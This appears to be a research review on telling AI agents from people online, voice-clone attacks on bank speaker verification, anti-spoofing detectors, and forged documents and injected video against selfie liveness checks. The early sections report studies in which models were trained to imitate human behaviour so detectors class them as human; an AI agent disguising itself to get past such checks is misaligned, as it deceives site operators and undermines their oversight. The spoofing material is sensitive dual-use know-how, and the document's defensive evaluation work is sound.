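On the 13 tasks where agents did about as well as people, process measures, which capture how a task was done, told the two apart with a mean AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for results alone. The researchers had chosen those tasks for their similar results, so the second figure had to be low. Across all 30 tasks, process measures were still better, but by a smaller margin, at about 0.87 against 0.77 for results alone.

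A check with an AUC of 0.88 would also miss many agents if it were set to flag few people. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people catches about half of the agents, and one that flags 1% catches a quarter. Combining five such tasks could catch about 92% of agents while flagging 1% of people, provided the tasks gave independent evidence. But five tasks could take a visitor up to five minutes, and the check would no longer be invisible.

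### Training a model to behave like a person

Rmus and colleagues also tested whether training could remove the differences. In three decision tasks, they counted how often a classifier trained to distinguish people from ordinary models classified a model's run as a person's. One of the models was Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 experiments. The team trained more models on people's choices in a single task, and trained others to reproduce statistics of human behaviour in that task as well.

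| Model | Same task | Same task, measures left out of training | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial agents | 20% or less | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Trained on people's choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on behavioural statistics too | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The largest model trained on the statistics passed the classifier as human 90.5% of the time on the task it was trained for. On a new task, most of that advantage disappeared, and the trained models passed as human no more often than the best untrained agent had.

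This is encouraging for anyone who can keep changing the task, and the paper proposes generating new ones automatically. A large site might have an advantage because it can observe how its own visitors behave on a new task, while an attacker has to collect that data. But three tasks is a small sample, and Centaur's 44% suggests that broad training on human choices helps a model on more than one task. The classifier also had no examples from the trained models, and a company that caught some could train its detector to recognise them.

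Three of the paper's four authors, Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal, work at Proof of Human, a company that sells behaviour-based bot detection. Their *AI Capability isn't Humanness* describes humans and language models as working under fundamentally different constraints, and predicts that scaling AI "will only widen this gap". That may be true of models by default, but a detector needs the gap to remain when someone deliberately makes a model imitate people. For example, a program with a perfect memory can be trained to forget the middle of a list, as people tend to.

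Companies that sell detection disagree about how long software will take to imitate human behaviour. hCaptcha expects the differences between people and models to be "very difficult to eradicate" and useful for years. CloudResearch, which sells fraud detection for online surveys, says developers could remove the current signs within months. Evidence from reCAPTCHA v3 favours CloudResearch's more cautious view. Ousat and colleagues cite two earlier teams that trained software to move a pointer in ways that improved its score, and one team's software got past the check up to 99.6% of the time after months of practice. Process signals may well outlast any one type of puzzle, particularly if companies keep them secret or change them often, but developers can train against a signal once they know it.

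### Sellers' tests of their own products

Proof of Human has also compared five detectors, including its own. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, published under the company's former name, Roundtable, tested each detector with 150 bot sessions. These were split equally among simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents, and covered five everyday tasks, such as signing up or writing a review. The company's product caught 87% of the sessions, against 69% for reCAPTCHA v3 and 33% for Turnstile, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication that was not very impressed by the company's pitch.

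The benchmark included no human visitors, as the company acknowledges, so a detector that called everyone a bot would have scored 100%. reCAPTCHA v3's result depends on where the testers set its threshold, and without people in the test, nobody can tell how many a stricter setting would have wrongly flagged. No one adapted a bot to a particular detector either. Roundtable reports on its current product page, *Invisible, continuous verification*, that its system catches 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of people. If those rates held on a site with 10,000 visitors, 100 of them agents, the system would catch about 99 agents and wrongly flag about 20 people. That would be excellent, but the company chose the benchmark and produced both numbers.

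Resemble AI, another seller, compared its new detector with six other tools and reported an even more lopsided result. Its detector caught at least 98.8% of the disguised AI agents, while the best of the others caught 14.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). Resemble gave neither the number of sessions nor the share of people it flagged by mistake.

CloudResearch has proposed a better design. It offers $50,000 to anyone whose AI agent gets past its detection in a live survey with 500 verified people and 500 agents mixed at random. A team from MIT will judge the contest and publish the detection and false positive rates.

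### Privacy and unusual visitors

Invisible scoring collects data on everyone, including the great majority who were never under suspicion, whereas puzzles inconvenience only the people who see them. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* reports 206 million Precursor evaluations in a single day, across 73,438 customer domains. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* says that the script records the rhythm of typing but not the keys, and that it does not link the signals to user accounts or lasting profiles. These limits are meaningful, but visitors have to take them on trust. Typing rhythm is also sensitive in itself, because researchers have used it to recognise individuals since the early 1980s.

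Scoring based on history creates a different privacy problem, because it rewards people for being easy to track. reCAPTCHA v3 has much more evidence that a visitor is human if they stay signed in to a Google account and never clear their cookies than if they browse privately. The home page demonstration of Cap (2026), an open-source alternative that sites run themselves, includes a visitor who gets a harder puzzle because of their privacy extension. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* describes how the browser counts the CAPTCHAs its users meet, with separate counts for private and normal browsing and for different privacy settings. Published figures from that data would show how much extra trouble people face for protecting their privacy, which none of the tests above measured.

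False rejections also repeatedly affect the same people. A person who misreads a puzzle can try again and will probably pass, but someone with an unusual browser or a screen reader will look just as unusual on the next attempt. They may also score badly at many sites, because about nine in ten of the checks that Ousat and colleagues found were Google's. An average false reject rate of 1% could mean that everyone fails one visit in a hundred, or that one person in a hundred can hardly ever get in. A site can let that person in by offering another way to verify after a low score. If it simply refuses them, its operator may never find out about the mistake.

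Worley (2026), product chief of the fraud-prevention company SEON, says in the opinion piece *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* that genuine shoppers who shop through an AI agent also increasingly trigger anti-bot systems.

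## Voice as proof of identity

CAPTCHAs and browser scores try to separate people from software, but a bank's telephone staff need to know which person is calling. They used to check this by asking security questions, such as the caller's date of birth. Since the mid-2010s, many banks and some government offices have accepted the caller's voice instead, using automatic speaker verification.

### From a voice to a yes or no

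HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* describes how the UK tax authority identifies callers by voice. A caller enrols by saying "my voice is my password" up to five times, and software turns the sound and rhythm of the recordings into a numerical pattern called a voice print. On later calls, the customer repeats the phrase, and the system compares it with the voice print of the person they claim to be. The system also compares the caller's voice with a generic voice print built from HMRC's customer database to estimate how often the wrong person would match.

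In most modern systems the voice print is a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The neural network that produces it has trained on recordings of thousands of people, and has learned to give similar vectors to two recordings of one person and dissimilar vectors to recordings of different people. If *e* is the vector from enrolment and *v* the vector from the new call, the usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity

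$$s(e,v) = \frac{e \cdot v}{\|e\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so only their directions count. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The system accepts the caller if *s* is at least θ, a threshold the operator chooses. Amazon's call-centre product, for example, had clients set the threshold as a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

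The choice of θ trades false accepts against false rejects. Suppose that strangers score 0.2 on average against a customer's voice print, the customer scores 0.7, and a good synthetic copy of the customer scores 0.6. Suppose also that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then:

| Threshold θ | Strangers accepted | Customers rejected | Copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
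| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.003% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.7 | under 0.0001% | 50% | 16% |

A threshold of 0.5 works well against strangers, but no threshold works well against copied voices. Even at 0.65, halfway between the average scores for customers and copies, the system would reject 31% of customers and still accept 31% of copies.

The network is trained to recognise a customer who says different words, uses another phone or has a cold, so it discards those differences and keeps the features that distinguish one speaker from another. Voice-cloning software is designed to reproduce the same features, so a good copy scores like the original. The network usually hasn't been trained to tell human speech from synthetic speech, because its training recordings contained only people.

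### How often copies pass

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank tested voice verification against cloned speech. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. Each system then produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per person. The team set the verifier's threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors would pass, the same limit that NIST sets.

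| Cloning system | Average similarity to the real speaker | Copies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| Middle | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Strongest | 0.679 | 82.7% |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The strongest system's copies averaged well inside that range, and the other two systems' copies averaged just below it. Even the weakest system's copies passed more than 4,000 times as often as ordinary impostors.

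A stricter threshold would not have fixed the verifier. If the scores of all three systems follow bell curves of the same width, the figures in the table imply a threshold of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. Accepting no more than 7% of the strongest copies, the maximum that NIST recommends for deliberate fakes, would require a threshold of about 0.84, which is higher than most genuine customers score. Meeting the same limit for the weakest copies would require a threshold of about 0.72, which would reject roughly half of genuine customers.

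The exact percentages may not carry over to a bank. The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the team got these numbers from a research model of a standard design that it trained itself. The training data, a public collection called VoxCeleb, consists mostly of celebrity interviews in English, so a model trained on Mandarin might have separated these speakers better. A bank's system may also use a fixed phrase, which makes comparison easier. The cloning systems had 20 minutes of clean speech per person, more than a fraudster could find for most customers, although *LJ-Spoof* (Subramani, Ali and Malik, 2026) says that some open systems now work from a few seconds. The team also did not pass the audio through a telephone line, which strips out detail that both a verifier and a cloned voice depend on.

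Language probably matters less, since nothing in the mechanism is specific to Mandarin, and a test on a live British system had already succeeded in 2023. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how the reporter Joseph Cox phoned Lloyds Bank, entered a date of birth and played a synthetic copy of Cox's own voice saying the bank's pass phrase. After several failed attempts, one worked, and Cox could see balances and recent transfers. One reporter's test of one account is too little to estimate a failure rate, but it shows why retries matter. If the weakest copies in the Mandarin study had three independent tries each, 82% would succeed at least once.

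### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank can also run a separate program that checks the recording for signs that a computer produced it. Researchers call this anti-spoofing. Amazon's product had an acceptance threshold for the voice match and a separate score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of a fake, which AWS describes in *VoiceSpoofingRisk*.

A detector learns from recordings labelled real or synthetic, and picks up any consistent differences between the two sets. Many speech generators end with a vocoder, a component that turns a description of the sound into a waveform. Vocoders tend to leave small irregularities, such as breaks in the timing of the sound waves and distorted resonances in the vowels, and a detector trained on their output becomes good at finding them. Generators that build the waveform in another way leave different traces, or fewer, which the detector has not learned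 to find.

Hong and colleagues trained a leading type of detector on the output of their three cloning systems. They reported its equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real clips:

| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New speakers, same three cloning systems | 0.83% |
| Two public English test sets from 2021 | 3.48% and 4.59% |
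| Noise with a tenth of the voice's power | 16.24% |
| Eight newer generators absent from the training data | 24.84% |

The last test had 326 clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic, with about 21 synthetic clips per generator. Chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because clips from one generator tend to succeed or fail together. Even an error rate of 15% would be 18 times the first figure.

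The detector's error rose only to 3% or 5% on the English sets, even though they also contain fakes from generators absent from its training data. Those generators date from 2021 or earlier, and many share the weaknesses of the systems it was trained on. The detector therefore worked on a new language and on unseen generators similar to those in its training data, but failed on newer designs. The team traced many of the failures to diffusion models, which build speech by gradually removing noise and can produce natural breathing and rhythm.

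Retraining helps in both cases. Adding noise to the training clips cut the error in noisy conditions from 16.24% to 2.55%, and Subramani and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining restored detectors that had missed diffusion-generated speech. They also built a training set of more than 3 million clips based on a single speaker, using about 30 families of generator in 500 variations. They need the variations because a detector trained only on a generator's default settings may not recognise its other output. But detector makers can't train on a new generator's output until that generator exists. According to Hong and colleagues, new designs appear monthly, while retraining takes months or years.

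### Putting a ceiling on a detector's error

A test on 326 clips gives an estimate, and a bank might prefer a guarantee that the error is no worse than some figure. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, published a method for this in March. Let *p* be the probability that the detector gives a synthetic clip of being real, so that the detector makes a mistake when *p* exceeds ½. For any positive number *t*, the quantity $e^{t(p-1/2)}$ is greater than 1 whenever the detector is wrong and greater than 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore at least as large as the share of mistakes:

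$$\Pr(p > \tfrac{1}{2}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(p-1/2)}\right]$$

The tester generates many synthetic clips, calculates this average and chooses the *t* that makes it smallest. Since a sample can give too low an average by luck, the method draws *k* batches of *n* clips, takes the highest batch average and divides it by a number δ a little below 1. The chance that the result is still too low is at most

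$$\left(\frac{1}{1+n(1-\delta)^2/c^2}\right)^{k}$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of the exponential quantity divided by its mean. With three batches of 1,000 clips, δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, this comes to less than one in 1,000. The full method adds a further allowance because the tester has to estimate *c* as well.

The upper bound can be far above the real error rate. Suppose a detector gives 99 out of 100 fakes a 0.1 probability of being real, and gives the other one a probability of 0.9. It is wrong about 1% of the fakes, but the smallest bound the formula can give is 20%. A detector that makes rare but confident mistakes will therefore look much worse than it is, which is acceptable in a safety test but makes products harder to compare.

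Kushnir and colleagues present the method as suitable for unseen generators, which is true in the sense that the detector need not have trained on them. But the tester still needs clips from the generator, so nobody can calculate a ceiling for a system that has not yet been released. The guarantee also covers only clips drawn at random from a chosen range of texts and settings, so it does not apply when a fraudster makes many clips and plays only the most convincing one.

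### Who still accepts a voice

NIST's 2025 guidelines ban voice matching, even as one of two factors: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST allows face and fingerprint matching, but only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, and the user must always have a non-biometric alternative. The guidelines apply to the online services of US federal agencies, and neither banks nor foreign governments have to follow them.

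HMRC is instead introducing voice checks. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) reports that staff began offering enrolment on the helplines for income tax through payroll in July 2025, Self Assessment and tax debts in August, Child Benefit in October and National Insurance in November. Speed was a large part of the motive. BBC's *HMRC to use voice recognition to speed up calls* reports that in the first 11 months of the 2023–24 financial year HMRC's phone system cut off 43,690 people who had waited 70 minutes. The minister who announced the plan said voice would get callers through security "faster and more securely".

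The February 2025 version of HMRC's notice told callers that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen". HMRC stores the prints in a proprietary format, separately from customers' details, so a stolen one would be hard to use. But an impostor needs only speech that produces a similar print. The notice also promises that HMRC's fraud detection will stop anyone from copying a customer's voice, but doesn't say how well the detection works.

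Australia's tax office has kept voice login too. Callers can still enrol and verify a voice print under its *Privacy notice* (2026), published in January, and the system also works in the office's app, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*. Biometric Update's *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics* reported that by 2018 the system held 3.4 million voice prints and had shortened the average inquiry by 48 seconds, and that the benefits agency Centrelink also identified callers by voice. In March 2023 Guardian Australia journalist Nick Evershed used a cloned voice and a customer reference number to get through Centrelink's voice check on Evershed's own account.

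The clearest withdrawal is by Amazon, which launched its call-centre voice login in 2021 and ended support on 20 May 2026, a date announced in AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. Cloning may have had little to do with the decision. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand blames poor understanding of the technology and too little investment. Amazon also directed its customers to another voice-security company, Pindrop.

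The evidence about banks is patchier. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* describes the bank adding voice login in 2024, a year after Cox's test, as part of a €34 million upgrade. Scamicide, a consumer-fraud blog, complained in its *Scam of the day* (February 2026) that many banks still accept a voice as a password and call it safe. Goldstein and Sattar's *The voice fraud threat to banking* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which banks use voice-analysis software as one layer of fraud monitoring, alongside the caller's behaviour and the details of the transaction. The article appeared in the American Bankers Association's journal, but Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud detection, and the article describes what banks "typically" do without saying how many do it.

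### Is voice worth keeping as one layer?

Lloyds made the industry's case in its reply to Vice, saying that voice login was more secure than questions based on personal knowledge, that phone-banking fraud had dropped markedly since the bank introduced it, and that Lloyds had not seen a synthetic voice used against a customer. Vice partly agreed, advising that most people were probably better off with voice login, except public figures with many recordings online. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, a digital banking director at Stearns Bank argues for keeping biometrics but combining them with other factors.

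The comparison with security questions is fair when an impostor has bought a customer's date of birth but has no copy of the voice. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence, because a bank can count only the synthetic voices it notices, and it is also out of date. Goldstein and Sattar report that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, though from a low starting point, and the figure does not separate out attacks on voice login. They add that many institutions still regard the threat as emerging.

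The Mandarin study allows a rough test of what the layer contributes. A check that admits a share *a* of impostors divides the number of successful attacks by 1/*a*, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the other checks. The three cloning systems passed the verifier 60.7% of the time on average, which gives:

| Impostor | Voice check divides successes by | Honest callers the detector flags |
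|---|---|---|
| Stranger using their own voice | 10,000 | – |
| Clone, no detector | 1.6 | – |
| Clone, detector has not met the generator | 7 | 25% |
| Clone, detector trained on the generator | 200 | 0.8% |

The two detector rows probably overstate the protection, because they assume that clones that fool the verifier are no better than others at fooling the detector. A bank also could not flag a quarter of its honest callers, so it would have to loosen the detector and miss more fakes. Even the best detector's 0.8% false alarm rate is high when fraud is rare. Goldstein and Sattar cite data in which about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. If every such call used a cloned voice, that detector would raise about six false alarms for each cloned call it caught.

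Those figures are also for clean audio, and Goldstein and Sattar confirm that many detectors lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls because of noise and compression. Investors still expect detectors to sell. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, reports a $25 million funding round for the voice company Modulate and a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028.

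A voice check adds a layer of security only if the caller must also pass another check. Lloyds required both a date of birth and a voice match. At HMRC, an enrolled caller who passes the voice check skips the security questions, and one who fails it, perhaps because of laryngitis, answers the questions instead. Suppose a fraudster has a 60% chance of passing with a cloned voice and a 50% chance with stolen answers. If the fraudster must pass both checks, the chance of success is 30%. If passing either is enough, it is 80%, compared with 50% for the questions alone. HMRC's staff may look harder at someone who fails the voice check, which would lower the 80% figure, but offering voice as an alternative cannot make the questions more secure.

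A voice that doesn't match is still a reason for a bank to check further, for instance by calling the customer back, because fraudsters who don't use a clone will fail the comparison. A match should not excuse the caller from any other check. This arrangement is harder on customers whose voices change through illness or age. HMRC's assessment also lists customers who have gone through gender reassignment. They must withdraw their consent, wait for an overnight deletion and call again to record a new voice print.

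## Selfies, identity documents and liveness tests

A voice check compares a caller with an earlier recording of the customer. A bank opening an account for a stranger has no such recording, so it relies on a government-issued identity document. In this process, called remote identity proofing, the applicant photographs the document with a phone and takes a selfie or a short video, and software decides whether the document is real and whether it belongs to the person holding the phone.

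### From a photographed card to an account

GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, describes the usual sequence. The service works out which person the applicant claims to be, checks that the document and details are genuine, and then checks that the applicant is that person. In a typical app this comes to five steps, and each assumes that something is hard to fake:

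| Step | What the service does | What should be hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Document photo | Reads the card and looks for tampering | The card's printing and security features |
| Record check | Compares the details with official records | A consistent set of facts about a real person |
| Face match | Compares the selfie with the card's portrait | Someone else's face |
| Liveness test | Looks for signs of a living person at the camera | Being present now |
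| Decision | Combines the results, often with a code sent to a phone | All of these together |

The record check is already weak. GAO urges agencies to assume that criminals have people's personal details, and the identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) bans verifying applicants by quizzing them about their personal history.

The face match performs much better. The US Department of Homeland Security tested it in 2025 with 1,632 volunteers using ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. But a match shows only that two pictures are of the same person. A fraudster can pass even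 a perfect face match with a forged card that carries the fraudster's own photograph, which the document check has to catch, or with a stolen card and a synthetic copy of its owner's face, which the liveness test has to catch.

### Forged documents

Homeland Security also tested seven commercial document checkers on identity documents from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied by its own investigators. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum threshold. One accepted 13.8% of fakes while rejecting only 0.6% of genuine documents. Another accepted over 10% of fakes but less than 3% of genuine documents. Microblink says the clear winner was its own system, and reports that it accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents.

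NIST's limits for automated document checks are looser, allowing a system to accept up to 10% of fakes and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground site that sold images of fake passports and licences for about $15 each until police arrested its operator, who pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000. If those images were as good as the fakes in an official test, a checker at NIST's limit would accept one in ten, so each success would cost a buyer about $150 on average. At that price, the fakes may be too expensive for opening spam accounts but still worth buying for loan fraud.

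Das and colleagues also tested nine publicly available models on AI-made cards. They produced 140 fakes with generative image editing, printed them on plastic, photographed each with four devices, and mixed the results with 136 images of genuine cards. Four of the results show the range:

| Detector | Fakes accepted | Genuine cards rejected | Genuine cards rejected if only 1% of fakes may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
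| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 100% |
| A specialist forgery detector | 31% | 76% | 98% |

The specialist detector was trained on *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of invented ID cards made for research on forgery detection. It learned to handle those cards but mistook most real ones for forgeries. This is partly because privacy law prevents researchers from publishing large sets of genuine identity documents, so public detectors are trained on mock-ups. Das and colleagues note that systems trained on companies' private collections do considerably better, and their benchmark included no commercial document checker. The general-purpose models were also a generation or more behind the best available when the team ran the tests in June 2026. The results are therefore a good reason not to use an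 off-the-shelf model as a document checker, but they are a poor estimate of how well a bank's supplier performs.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argues that the danger may be overstated. Judged as a document examiner would judge them, the images from a range of public models had the general look of a document but not the textures that particular inks, engraving and card materials leave. Vinogradov also suspects that underground sellers mostly paste new details into templates of real documents and use AI for little more than the portrait. Das and colleagues found that, in 200 attempts at filling in text fields, an image model reproduced the script correctly in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones.

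Vinogradov's evidence is one expert's opinion of selected examples, with no error rates. Most forgeries also face an easier test. An examiner with a magnifier can check the texture of the ink, but a bank's software gets a compressed phone photograph, which loses much of that texture even when the card is genuine. A forger can also use AI for the portrait alone and still produce a forged card.

### Liveness tests

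A passive liveness test analyses the selfie alone, while an active one requires the applicant to do something, such as turn their head. Both check for signs that the camera is photographing a picture, a screen or a mask. For instance, a screen adds a faint pattern to the image, and paper reflects light differently from skin.

The 2025 Homeland Security tests covered six active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three active systems and one passive system accepted few enough fakes to meet the threshold. The passive system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes, rejected under 0.5% of genuine people and took 2.3 seconds. The best-known active system to meet every threshold accepted 3.3% of fakes, rejected 4.8% of genuine people and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack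 but rejected about 6% of genuine people.

NIST recommends the 7% limit on accepted fakes for logins but requires it for remote identity-proofing services that compare faces automatically. The tests must follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. Several products can evidently meet these requirements, but the standard covers only fakes shown to a camera.

### Video that never passed through a camera

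In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's picture with synthetic video in the data stream between the sensor and the software that analyses its output (Carta, 2025, *Injection attack*). Better liveness tests have encouraged attackers to move from presentation to injection. Carta, who edited the European standard for injection, told an industry meeting that good systems easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera (Biometric Update, *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*).

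A presentation test cannot measure resistance to injection because injected video lacks the clues the test relies on. Nobody has photographed a screen or a mask, so there is no screen pattern or odd reflection to find. The software has to determine whether the video came from a real sensor, which depends on the security of the phone as much as on the picture. Das and colleagues make the same point about documents. Their 140 fakes were easier to detect than injected images would be, because printing and photographing a card leaves traces.

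The standards divide accordingly:

| Standard | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Fakes shown to the camera | Current edition 2023 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Fakes fed in place of the camera's output | European, approved provisionally in October 2024 for three years |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | The same, internationally | ISO took up the project around the start of 2025 |

CEN/TS 18099 excludes all presentation testing and any evaluation of cryptographic parts such as a phone's secure chip, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2025). A product therefore needs a separate presentation test, and passing both tests doesn't show that its cryptography is sound. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's own product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of outside testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of people. The claim would be more informative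 if it included the number and variety of attempts.

There are fewer independent figures for injection. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers. In 36 the volunteers appeared as themselves, and in the other 72 a program swapped in another person's face live and sent the result in place of the camera's video. A deepfake detector that had not trained on either face-swap program scored each session. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random genuine session) was 0.878 when volunteers held still and 0.988 when they followed random instructions to turn, smile or cover part of the face.

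The complete system, which also checked that people followed the instructions, let through two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1%. With so few genuine sessions, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The team discarded sessions that timed out, which may have included genuine people who were slow. If 1% of a bank's applicants were impostors and the measured rates held, 92% of the people this system turned away would be genuine.

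Asking people to cover part of the face made detection worse against one of the two programs, lowering the detector's AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. Firc and colleagues call this result exploratory, but it matters because NIST requires staff who verify people on live video to give random cues, and one of its two examples is moving an object in front of the face. Covering the face also slowed the attacks, and response time was a better sign of an attack for this kind of action than for any other. A service that uses such cues would benefit from timing the response as well as checking how it looks.

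NIST acknowledges that liveness tests make injection harder but do not stop every case. It requires remote services to look for signs of a substituted camera or a tampered phone and to analyse images for forgery. The services must also test their analysis tools against available fakes and record how many the tools miss.

### What the authorities have seen

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned banks in November 2024 that their reports of suspected deepfake fraud had been rising since 2023. The suspected fraud often involved forged or altered identity documents. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, published a study of AI and deepfakes in December 2025. According to Plenitude's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026), the FATF found that criminals use deepfakes to get past biometric and identity checks,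 and that they build "synthetic identities" by mixing real and invented details. Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud* lists confirming a customer's identity with independent sources among the remedies the study discusses.

GAO reports that suspicious accounts passed the identity checks of Login.gov, the shared login for US federal websites. Login.gov's anti-fraud team found signs of fraud in all of them and expected the attempts to become far more sophisticated. The accounts do not prove that AI forgeries passed the checks, because much identity fraud needs only stolen data.

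None of these reports measures how common the fraud is, and the published estimates are weak. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes login keys held on devices, has a projection on its website that AI deepfake fraud will grow 495% in 2026, but it doesn't say who calculated the figure or from what data. Deloitte projects that US fraud losses involving generative AI will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. A more modest and more useful figure comes from American Banker's spring 2025 survey of 125 finance executives, a third of whom said their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their procedures.

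Some regulators have responded by asking for more biometrics. In July 2026 Mexico's banking commission added face recognition and liveness tests to the fingerprint checks that banks make in branches, and required a match of at least 90% with government records. Each system scores similarity on its own scale, so a 90% threshold could let through one impostor in a million on one product and one in a hundred on another. A rule that set a maximum false accept rate would be easier to enforce and harder for a bad product to meet.

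### Guessing an age from a face

Websites that must keep children out can use the same camera for a simpler check, in which software estimates the visitor's age without asking for a name or document. NIST's *FATE Age Estimation And Verification* gives the best average error in 2014 as 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the best was 2.5 years for South Asian women by February 2026, though accuracy still differs between groups. Because errors of that size matter most near the legal age, many sites admit people on the estimate alone only if they look at least 25. In May the best system at that threshold wrongly passed about 1.7% of the minors tested, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

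These figures describe how well software judges a face, regardless of whose it is. An impostor at a bank has to resemble one particular cardholder, but a child trying to look 25 can use any adult face, real or synthetic. The site has no document to compare the face with, so the check depends almost entirely on the liveness test and on the images coming from a real camera.

### Chips and trusted cameras

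Defenders of remote proofing argue that nobody should rely on a single check. By the best figures from the Homeland Security tests, a forger who had to beat both the document check and the liveness test would succeed about once in 6,700 attempts, and the two checks together would reject under 4% of honest people. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but they are not fully independent, because an attacker who controls the video stream can feed forged images to both.

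Reading the document's chip restores some of the independence. A modern passport contains a chip with the holder's details and portrait, digitally signed by the issuing country. A phone held against the passport reads the chip, and the bank checks the signature, which will not match if a forger has altered the name or portrait. NIST puts signed evidence in its highest class. At the middle of its three assurance levels, a service can accept one signed document where it would otherwise need two.

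The signature proves that a country issued the document, but not who is holding it. NIST therefore requires a further step for passports, such as a face match or a code mailed to the holder's address. Das and colleagues add that an attacker may relay signals from a genuine chip elsewhere. Chip reading is very effective against invented identities, but much less so against someone with a stolen passport and a synthetic copy of its owner's face.

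To stop that attacker, the service has to be able to trust the camera. NIST recommends, but does not require, that services authenticate the camera or request an attestation from the phone. At NIST's highest level, a trained staff member must deal with the applicant on site, through devices that the service controls rather than the applicant's own.

These checks are easiest for people with a new phone and a passport. Many people have neither a chipped document nor a phone that can read one. The phone matters even when the check doesn't read a chip. In an earlier round of Homeland Security tests, error rates varied significantly between phone models, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Paravision, which sells a passive test, reports the department's finding that some active liveness tests made more mistakes with older people.

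NIST recommends that services offer a "trusted referee", a trained person who can weigh unusual evidence, to applicants who may need one, including disabled and homeless people, those without bank accounts and victims of identity theft. Services may also let someone vouch for the applicant, or post a code to an address that official records confirm. Posted codes are slow, and a relative can intercept them, but NIST considers them a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks, since a fraudster has to collect each letter.

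Impostors can also use any alternative to the chip check. Someone who cannot forge a chip can claim to have no chipped document and ask for the route that accepts a photograph, or for a video call with a referee, who may then see a synthetic face. NIST tells services to make their routes comparably strong overall. If a bank does not, forgers can avoid its chip reader by choosing a weaker route.

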